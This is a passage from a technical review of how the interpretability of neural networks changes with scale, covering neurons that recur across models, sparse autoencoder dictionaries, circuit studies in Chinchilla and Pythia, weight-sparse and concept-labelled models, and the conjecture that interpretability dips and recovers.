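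A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple description or that GPT-4 failed to find one. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the analysis tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. If larger models have more neurons like this, their scores could fall even though each neuron still has one function.

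### Neurons that recur across models

Any judge, human or automated, has to decide what counts as one feature. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) avoided this decision by counting what they call Rosetta Neurons, which are neurons that recur in independently trained models. A neuron that detects something common in the data should have a counterpart in another model, while one that responds to an arbitrary mixture of features probably won't, because another model would mix them differently.

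To compare two language models, they ran about 10 million tokens of text through both and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at every position. Models can divide the same text into different tokens, so they averaged activations over stretches of text that start and end at the same place in both. They then correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the one the other correlates with best. If neuron 12 in model A correlates best with neuron 90 in model B, but neuron 90 correlates better with another neuron in A, the two don't match. For vision, they compared models that recognize images with models that generate them, using 50,000 generated images.

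The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had about 100 million to 30 billion weights, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The vision models had up to 5 billion weights and 600,000 neurons. In both cases, the number of matched neurons closely followed

matched neurons = c × (total neurons)^α

with an exponent α between about 0.5 and 0.7. The range was the same when a neuron had to match across three families instead of two.

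An exponent below 1 means that as the network grows, matched neurons become more numerous but make up a smaller share of it. Dravid and colleagues found that 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons in Pythia-160M, or 7.2%, matched neurons in GPT-2. At α = 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons, about 1.8 million, would have 50^0.6 ≈ 10.5 times as many matched ones, or about 28,000. That is 1.5% of its neurons.

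Dravid and colleagues tested whether larger models have more matches merely because there are more candidates. They first matched untrained networks, which had few matches and no clear trend with size. They then shuffled the positions in one trained model so that its activations no longer lined up with the same text in the other, which left only about 20 to 100 matches, again without a clear trend.

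Another possible explanation is that larger models often train on more data. To rule this out, Dravid and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that had the same size and training recipe but different random seeds. At each checkpoint, models of every size had been trained on the same number of tokens. The table shows the number of matches before training and after 300 billion tokens.

| Model | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share matched after training |
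| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent was 0.68 at the end of training and had hardly changed since about 50 billion tokens. It was less stable earlier. After 2 billion tokens, it was 1.11, and the two largest models had more matches than at the end. So the sublinear trend develops during training, but the data added after about 50 billion tokens does not explain it.

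These models differ in depth as well as width, but the three smallest all have six layers. From the first to the third, width quadruples and the number of matches roughly triples, so matches grow approximately as width to the power 0.8. Three small models are too few to establish a trend in width, but this comparison weakly suggests that part of the fall in the matched share comes from adding layers.

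The trend also does not hold in DINOv3, a more recent vision model, where the number of matches did not rise steadily with size. Its training constrains some statistics of its internal representations to stay close to their values from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are distributed among neurons.

### Comparing the exponent with the limits

The kernel limit fits these results badly. If hidden neurons kept their random initial weights, trained networks would have about as many matches as untrained ones, but the trained Pythia-410M has about 50 times as many. Theories in which neurons learn predict different exponents for the number of readable neurons.

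| Assumption | Exponent | Share of readable neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each role belongs to a fixed share of the layer | 1 | Constant |
| Neurons specialize in one feature under lazy output scaling | 0.5 | Falls as 1/√N |
| One strong ReLU neuron represents each of a fixed number of classes | 0 | Falls as 1/N |

If matched neurons are a good proxy for readable ones, the measured exponents rule out the first and last rows as complete descriptions of these models. The second row's exponent is within the measured range, but this may be a coincidence. It describes how many neurons encode the same feature in a small network, whereas most of the matched neurons in a language model presumably encode different features.

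Matching can also miss readable neurons. Suppose two models each have ten neurons for French text, and each neuron's activation is the same French signal plus its own noise. Every French neuron in model A then correlates best with the least noisy one in model B, and vice versa, so only one pair matches. With a hundred such neurons in each model, there would still be only one match. The number of matches may therefore be closer to the number of distinct shared features than to the number of readable neurons.

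Dravid and colleagues found more pairs but similar exponents when they accepted pairs in which each neuron was among the other's few best matches. This check would detect a few copies of a neuron but not hundreds. However, the number of matches kept rising across the whole range of sizes, whereas a layer with a fixed set of roles would stop gaining distinct features as it got wider. Larger models therefore seem to have more kinds of shared neuron, not only more copies.

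These neurons also respond to different kinds of text as models grow. Dravid and colleagues looked at the 20 passages that activated each matched neuron most. In larger Pythia models, code and mathematics were increasingly overrepresented among these passages, while general prose and conversation became less common. Random unmatched neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models train on the same mixture of text, so the larger models did not see more code. The shift is consistent with networks using neurons for rarer features as they grow, a change that an infinite-width limit with a fixed set of neuron roles leaves out.

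One of these specialized neurons, in Pythia-6.9B, detects the programming language JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its average activation to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six languages. The selection scored 0.98 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, where 1 is perfect. An unmatched neuron from the same layer, also labelled as a JavaScript neuron, scored 0.09, and a random selection scored 0.06.

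### The capacity model

Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model in which features compete for clean neurons. They assume that features outnumber neurons at every network size. They rank the features by importance, meaning how much each one reduces the loss, and assume that the importance of the r-th feature is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1.

For each feature, the model looks at the neuron that represents it most cleanly and defines the feature's isolation as

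s = (variance in the neuron due to the feature) / (variance due to everything else)

An isolation of 3 means that one feature accounts for three quarters of a neuron's variance. If a feature has the same isolation s in two models, and the remaining variance is unrelated between them, the correlation between the feature's neurons in the two models is s/(1 + s). This correlation is 0.75 for an isolation of 3 but only 0.09 for an isolation of 0.1, so only well-isolated features produce reliable matches.

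The network then chooses isolations that maximize

w₁ log(1 + s₁) + w₂ log(1 + s₂) + …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the importances. The total isolation, s₁ + s₂ + …, cannot exceed a budget proportional to the number of neurons N. The logarithm means that making a noisy feature cleaner helps more than making an already clean one cleaner still.

At the best allocation, one more unit of isolation is worth the same for every feature that gets any. This value is w/(1 + s), and setting it equal across features gives

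s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to rank r₀ and zero for the rest. Making all the isolations add up to the budget gives an r₀ that grows as N^(1/β). The number of features above any fixed isolation grows at the same rate.

For example, if β = 2 and the budget is one unit of isolation per neuron, the solution is r₀ = 1 + √N.

| Neurons | Features with some isolation | Features with isolation of at least 3 | Isolation of the tenth feature |
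| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 101 | About 50 | About 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 | About 500 | About 10,000 |

With 100 times as many neurons, ten times as many features are clean enough to match. The rest of the added capacity goes to making the important features even cleaner. Most features still have no clean neuron and remain in superposition. Dravid and colleagues therefore predict that neurons polarize as networks grow, with matched neurons becoming more selective and a growing number of unmatched neurons staying polysemantic.

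The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. But nobody has measured β separately in these networks, so the exponents alone do not test the theory. The theoretical model also assumes that the loss depends on how well each feature can be read from a single neuron. In a real network, the next layer receives input from all the neurons at once and could recover a feature that is spread over many of them. The model therefore takes for granted that networks benefit from readable neurons. Dravid and colleagues say an important next step is to derive the pattern from training by gradient descent.

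### Do matched neurons become cleaner?

The prediction of polarization is easier to test. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how similar each neuron's output weights were to the direction of every token in the vocabulary. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarity scores, which measures how much a few scores stand out from the rest. Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve, and it would be 95 if 1% of tokens scored 1 and all others scored 0.

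Among matched neurons, the average rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5. Among unmatched neurons, it stayed near zero at every size in Pythia and remained low in the other two families. A low value doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because a neuron can have a single role other than promoting particular tokens, such as passing information to a later layer. But a second measure, the kurtosis of the total input each neuron receives across a dataset, showed similar trends in language and vision models.

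For vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron shared a single visual feature. As models grew, the share of neurons it judged monosemantic rose among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. To check these judgments, Dravid and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which of ten new images would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The share judged monosemantic fell when GPT-5.4 saw more images per neuron, but the gap between matched and unmatched neurons was stable, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

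Part of the trend could be a selection effect. If selective neurons are easier to match, and a smaller share of neurons match in larger models, the matched neurons will be more selective on average even if the overall mix of neurons doesn't change. In the Pythia comparison, the matched share fell from 16.8% to 5.3%. If matching picked the most selective neurons from a bell curve, that drop would raise their average from about 1.5 to 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. It would also slightly raise the average for unmatched neurons. In the vision models, the unmatched average fell instead, so selection alone doesn't explain the trend there. Selection could explain more of the trend in the language models, where unmatched neurons changed little.

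Matched neurons also contribute more to the network's predictions than unmatched ones. When Dravid and colleagues switched off the 2,672 matched neurons in Pythia-160M, its predictions became much worse than when they switched off the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers. They ran this test only on a small model, so it doesn't show whether matched neurons contribute as much in a large model, where they make up a smaller share of all neurons.

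### The case that most neurons are readable

In late 2026, several studies supported a more optimistic view of neurons in large language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "neuron poles". He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron with a different job on each side can therefore count as two poles with one main job each. Results were similar in other models with up to trillions of weights.

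Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons growing offshoots during training. One neuron began as a detector for the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains how the neuron's roles are related, but they may look like an arbitrary mixture if we see only the texts that activate it.

The 90% figure depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what one counts as a single job. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, also responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. Cammarata describes the figure as a rough guide.

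Tigges and colleagues tested similar claims in more detail on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role far more important than the others.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Given these descriptions, a language model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom activates a specialized neuron strongly. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage caused by switching the neuron off, where 100% is the most that such a replacement could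 repair.

Shone and Dunlap focused on what neurons contribute to the output. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. They found that this vector combined two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. A neuron can also add something that matches no recognizable concept, so the 1% figure doesn't measure the share of unreadable neurons.

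Other work suggests that studying neurons is useful in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that require training.

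These results fit the feature-learning limit much better than the kernel limit, but they provide little evidence about the effect of size. The improvement from 1.7% of neurons in 2023 to 90% of poles in 2026 does not show an effect of size, because the models, tools and definitions all changed. Tigges and colleagues studied only one model, and Shone and Dunlap's 1% is a single overall figure. Cammarata did vary size, but the language models also differed in architecture and training. The vision experiments are the clearest case. In them, larger networks stayed readable while their neurons became more specific, as one would expect if the number of distinct features grows with the network.

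### Sparsity across model sizes

inneratom-ai's comparison extends one of these tests to models of different sizes. The pattern in Gemma 3, a smaller share of neurons but a larger number, held in all four dense model families (those without experts).

| Family | Range of sizes | Increase in neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion weights | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 6.1-fold |
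| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 1.4-fold |

Comparing only the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, which differ 36-fold in total neurons, gives an exponent of about 0.84 for the number of neurons needed on each token. This is below 1 but higher than the exponent Dravid and colleagues found for neurons that match across models. The two exponents describe different quantities, since a model may need a neuron that nobody can interpret. If both held for the same model family, the number of needed neurons would grow faster than the number of matched neurons.

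inneratom-ai also found that the router can make neurons in mixture-of-experts models look cleaner than they are. An expert receives only certain tokens, so its neurons may respond to just a few of them because the router has already sorted the text. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method instead made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. However, that model also has an expert that is always active, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons that their method keeps from 7.8% to about 18%.

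### Why the two pictures can coexist

Much of the difference between Cammarata's 90% and the finding that matched neurons are a small and shrinking minority comes from what each study counts. Dravid and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to both cats and dogs is monosemantic if the category is mammals but polysemantic if the category is species. Cammarata counts a neuron as clean if it has one main function and minor related ones.

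A neuron can also be interpretable without matching a neuron in another model. Suppose one large model has neurons for makes of car and another has neurons for colours of car. A researcher could understand all of these neurons, but few would correlate strongly across the two models. If smaller versions of the models each had a single neuron for cars, those two neurons would match. Growth would then reduce the share of matched neurons without making any neuron harder to interpret.

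The two accounts still differ on unmatched neurons. Under the capacity model, these neurons should become more mixed as models grow, and the judgments of vision neurons support this. If Cammarata is right, most of them should have one main job even in very large models. One could test these predictions by auditing matched and unmatched neurons separately, with the same criteria, in several sizes of one model family. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim.

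## Evidence on features and circuits as models grow

A network's features may be separable and its mechanisms short even if most of its neurons are hard to interpret. Researchers look for features mainly with sparse autoencoders and for mechanisms by isolating circuits. Both methods work on large models, but describing a larger model usually requires more parts.

### Training and scoring a sparse autoencoder

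A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one very wide hidden layer. The version in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) takes a list of activations x from the residual stream and computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b

Each entry of z, called a latent, gives the strength of one dictionary direction, which is a column of W_dec. TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of k directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂, without specifying which features to find. People or language models then interpret the latents by reading the texts that activate them.

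Gao and colleagues divide the autoencoder's reconstruction error by the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 50 and the autoencoder's squared error is 10, the normalized error is 0.2.

They also put the reconstruction back into the language model and measured how much its predictions worsened. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and read one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on a common scale where 0% means setting the activations to zero and 100% means leaving them unchanged. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale, because setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage. It is more informative to compare the loss with that of models trained with less compute. With the autoencoder inserted, GPT-4 had the same loss as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

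Sharkey and colleagues cite this result as evidence that reconstruction errors are too high. They also cite work showing that a linear formula can predict much of the errors' direction and size from the original activations. What an autoencoder misses therefore has some structure, and it may include things the model uses.

### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for how the error on GPT-4 depends on k and the number of latents n. For k = 32, it works out to

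normalized error ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

A million latents give an error of about 0.36, and 16 million give 0.30. If the trend continued, a billion would give 0.25, and no dictionary would get below 0.20 without using more latents at a time. Even using 128 at a time (k = 128) only lowers this floor to 0.18. Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor may come from noise or from structure that a sum of a few directions doesn't capture.

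Large dictionaries also take a lot of compute to train. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training an autoencoder grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the dictionary size. A dictionary ten times as large therefore needs about 4.5 times as many tokens and about ten times as much compute per token, so the total compute rises about 45-fold.

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly.

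The result could arise because larger models represent more features or because they have more features active at once. If a small model has 32 active features on a typical token and a large one has 64, an autoencoder limited to 32 active latents per token must leave out half of the large model's active features, however clear each one is. The result shows that a description of fixed length fits larger models less well, but not that their features overlap more or are harder to understand individually.

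The size of a dictionary can also overstate how many features it contains. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents on a production model, but only 12 million had activated in the last 10 million tokens. The rest were considered dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, and reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder. Dead latents are therefore largely a failure of training, and the number of live latents is not a count of the model's features.

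*SAEBench* tested the effect of enlarging an autoencoder's dictionary while keeping the model the same. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, individual latents became easier to describe and the reconstructions did less damage to the model's predictions. But in most designs, a problem called feature absorption got worse. For example, a latent for "begins with e" may not activate on the word "elephant" because a more specific elephant latent activates instead. Both latents look clear, but the first now has exceptions that a researcher might not notice. The Matryoshka design, which has a built-in hierarchy, largely avoided the problem. All the autoencoders were trained on the same amount of data, which may have put the larger ones at a disadvantage.

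The improvement in descriptions also calls for some caution. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" gets a high score under a common automated method, even though the feature is inactive in many cases where the word appears. They warn that this failure gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. Description scores rise with model size even in transformers with random weights.

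A dictionary with one latent for every input would have zero error, and each latent would have a perfect description, but the dictionary would only be a copy of the data. Low error is therefore useful only if the dictionary has far fewer latents than there are inputs.

### A circuit in a 70-billion-weight model

Most early work on circuits used small models. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. They studied how, on multiple-choice questions, the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter (A, B, C or D).

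A transformer's final scores are, apart from a common rescaling, a sum of contributions from all its attention heads and MLP layers. Lieberum and colleagues could therefore calculate how much each component favoured the correct letter over the other three. Of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. To check whether these 45 components mattered, the researchers copied the components' activations from one question into the model's run on another, which recovered most of the model's performance on the first question.

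The most interesting components Lieberum and colleagues found were the "correct letter" heads. Earlier heads gather information from the text of the right answer and bring it to the last token. The correct letter heads use that information to find the matching label and copy its letter to the output. When they match labels, these heads use information that the researchers could compress to three dimensions without hurting performance, and that seemed to encode an item's position in a list.

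However, this account was incomplete, because part of the mechanism depends on the particular letters used as labels. When random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, the heads did not seem to help at all, and Chinchilla did the task badly.

The case study shows that the tools work at this size, but not that circuits stay small as models grow. The 45 components are only the last step of the mechanism, and the count treats a whole MLP layer, with all its neurons, as one component. Smaller Chinchilla models could not serve as a comparison, because the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights scored 25% and 26% when they had to answer with a letter, about the same as guessing.

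### The same circuit at different sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at checkpoints across 300 billion tokens of training. It used four tasks that small models can do. Three required the model to choose a pronoun that fits a name, a verb that agrees with its subject, or a year for a war to end that is later than the year it began. The fourth, indirect object identification, required the model to name the person receiving something. For example, given "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a drink to", the model should predict "Ann".

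For each task, Tigges and colleagues estimated the importance of every connection between heads and MLP layers. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all the others carried activations from an altered sentence, such as one where Ann hands over the drink.

They examined the algorithm most closely for indirect object identification. In the 160-million-weight model, some heads detect that a name has occurred before, others use this to steer attention away from it, and a third group promotes the remaining name. The same steps explained most of the performance in models up to 2.8 billion weights. The heads that act directly on the output accounted for more than 70% of it. The circuits differed in small ways, such as a type of head for spotting repeated tokens that appeared in the larger models' circuits but not in the smallest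 one's.

The algorithm stayed the same even as the heads that carried it out changed. In the 160-million-weight model, one head learned to copy the right name after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, but other heads took over.

On all four tasks, larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for verbs and for indirect objects, and 0.6 for pronouns. These correlations don't show how fast circuits grow with model size. Larger Pythia models also have more heads and layers, so a circuit can gain components while its share of the model stays the same or shrinks.

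This pattern resembles the feature-learning limit, where extra width adds copies of the same roles without changing the mechanism. But it only weakly supports that theory, because the models also differ in depth and the components are attention heads and whole MLP layers, not neurons. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow more varied algorithms.

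### Training with fewer connections

If ordinary training spreads mechanisms over many components, developers could try to prevent this. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

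They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the task loss at a target level, replacing each removed component's activation with its average over the training data. They then counted the remaining connections. At the same overall language-modelling loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model.

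The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. These components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher might be able to find this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

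Gao and colleagues also varied the width while keeping the number of layers fixed. Wider models gave a better trade-off between loss and circuit size. When the number of nonzero weights was also fixed, wider models had both lower loss and smaller circuits.

This is one of the few direct tests of width, but it keeps the number of nonzero weights fixed as the network widens. Doubling the width therefore halves the average number of connections per neuron, whereas in a dense network it doubles the number of inputs to each neuron. The extra width gives the model more ways to place its connections and more neurons to represent concepts separately, without adding connections that a researcher would have to trace. The result doesn't show that widening a dense network would make circuits smaller.

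There is some evidence that sparse and dense models use similar mechanisms. One sparse model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. They were right, and very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar capability.

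Sparse models, however, take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same capability, and Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Circuits for harder tasks also contain more components with mixed roles. According to OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

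Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how much of a weight-sparse transformer people could understand one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They counted a rule as good if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least three quarters of the weight's effect, and restoring it only everywhere else recovered at most a quarter.

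About 15% of the nonzero weights in the sparse Python model reliably passed. In a pair of models trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Only 0.4% passed in the dense Pythia-70M. Part of the gap may exist because very few weights in the dense models had a large effect on their own. But most of the nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models, so finding a small circuit for one task does not mean the whole network is readable.

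### Training with labelled concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts and trained Steerling, a language model from the company Guide Labs, to recognize those concepts. Just before the output, a concept module splits the model's activations into three parts: known concepts, which have human labels; unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels; and a remainder. Each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts.

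Madsen and colleagues trained models of this design across three orders of magnitude of compute. All four metrics they tracked improved with compute, both in models that generate one token at a time and in diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. They then used the smaller diffusion models to predict the metrics of Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights.

| Metric | Better direction | Predicted for Steerling-8B | Measured |
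| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in recognizing labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Statistical dependence between known and unknown concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Share of the output that comes from the concept module | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's label and the tokens it promotes, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The predictions were fairly close, although the last two metrics came out slightly worse than predicted. The large improvement in the second row depends on how the prediction is made. A formula that treats model size and data separately predicted 0.62, and the measured 1.55 is worse than that.

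Making Steerling-8B interpretable also seems to have lowered its performance only slightly. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

None of this shows what happens in ordinary training. Three of the four metrics closely track quantities that Steerling's training directly optimizes, and models usually get better at their training objectives with more compute. The fourth, the match with human labels, is more informative because the training objective doesn't directly reward it. But it still measures concept directions that exist only because Guide Labs supplied the labels.

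The share in the third row includes unknown concepts, so a high value doesn't mean that people can name the reasons for an output. For example, if known concepts contribute 1 to a token's score, unknown concepts 7 and the remainder 1, the concept module accounts for 8/9 of the total, or 89%, but concepts with human labels account for only 1/9, or 11%. The metrics also don't measure how the transformer layers before the module compute which concepts are present.

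Finally, Madsen and colleagues used the same concept library at every model size, so larger models had more room for each labelled concept. An ordinary language model can use the extra room for new features instead.

### Clear parts and too many parts

A model can be hard to understand because its parts are unclear or because it has too many of them. A model of any realistic size needs clear parts to be understandable. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers cannot search or list all the states of a large network unless they can break it into independent parts and understand each one on its own. For example, 20 on-or-off features have more than a million combinations, but 20 descriptions are enough if the features act independently.

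Even if every part has a clear description, there may be too many descriptions to read. About 15 million of the latents in GPT-4's dictionary were alive. Reading their descriptions at one minute each would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work, and this covers only one layer. Interactions between features would add far more to read, since even a thousand features have about 500,000 pairs.

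AI systems can write and check descriptions of a model's parts much faster than people can, so the number of parts is less of an obstacle than it used to be. The number still matters for finding out whether the list of parts is complete and what the parts do together. Even on optimistic assumptions, Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models.

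Whether larger models seem more interpretable also depends on whether researchers count what they understand or what they don't. Suppose they understand 90 of a small model's 100 mechanisms and 2,000 of a large model's 10,000. They understand far more mechanisms in the large model, but only 20% of the total, compared with 90% in the small one. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them risks widening with scale. The gap can widen even if every individual part becomes clearer.

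### Does interpretability fall and then recover?

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes the interpretability researcher's conjecture about how interpretability changes as models become more capable. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they don't have the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on confused substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer, up to roughly human-level performance. Beyond that level, models become less interpretable again because they start to use concepts that are well defined but unfamiliar to people.

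Olah based this conjecture on image models. In a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a post about the conjecture, he says handwritten-digit classifiers are easy to understand without a hidden layer but very hard to understand with one. AlexNet, a larger image classifier, has noticeably more readable neurons, and InceptionV1 has even more readable ones. He describes these as informal observations and the curve as a vague intuition that people shouldn't take too seriously. He also lists other possible causes, including overfitting and superposition.

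Later evidence from image models doesn't show the recovery continuing. In tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, no newer model did better than InceptionV1. Cammarata's improved versions of InceptionV1 stayed readable as they grew, which is compatible with a plateau in readability but doesn't show an increase.

For language models, even the initial fall is disputed. In an exchange quoted in the post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues that their curve is different because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. The post's author replies that large language models might not have reached the recovery yet. That is possible, but it makes the conjecture hard to test, since any decline could count as part of the valley.

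The results on features and circuits don't show interpretability falling and then rising with model size either. In the Pythia models, the algorithm for identifying indirect objects was about equally recognizable from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. The circuits grew, and larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries, but the conjecture is about the clarity of the parts rather than their number. Steerling's metrics improved steadily with size, but its training pushed them in that direction.

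The toy model of superposition suggests one way a valley in interpretability could arise. If the set of features is fixed, crowding rises and then falls as width increases. Olah thinks superposition is the main difficulty in interpreting language models. But if larger models keep learning new features from larger datasets, the crowding may never ease and interpretability may never recover.

A proper test would apply one measure of clarity to a single model family, from very small models to the most capable. To detect the final decline, the measure would also have to work for concepts that are clear but have no human name. Steerling's match with human labels could not do this because it scores only concepts people had already named.
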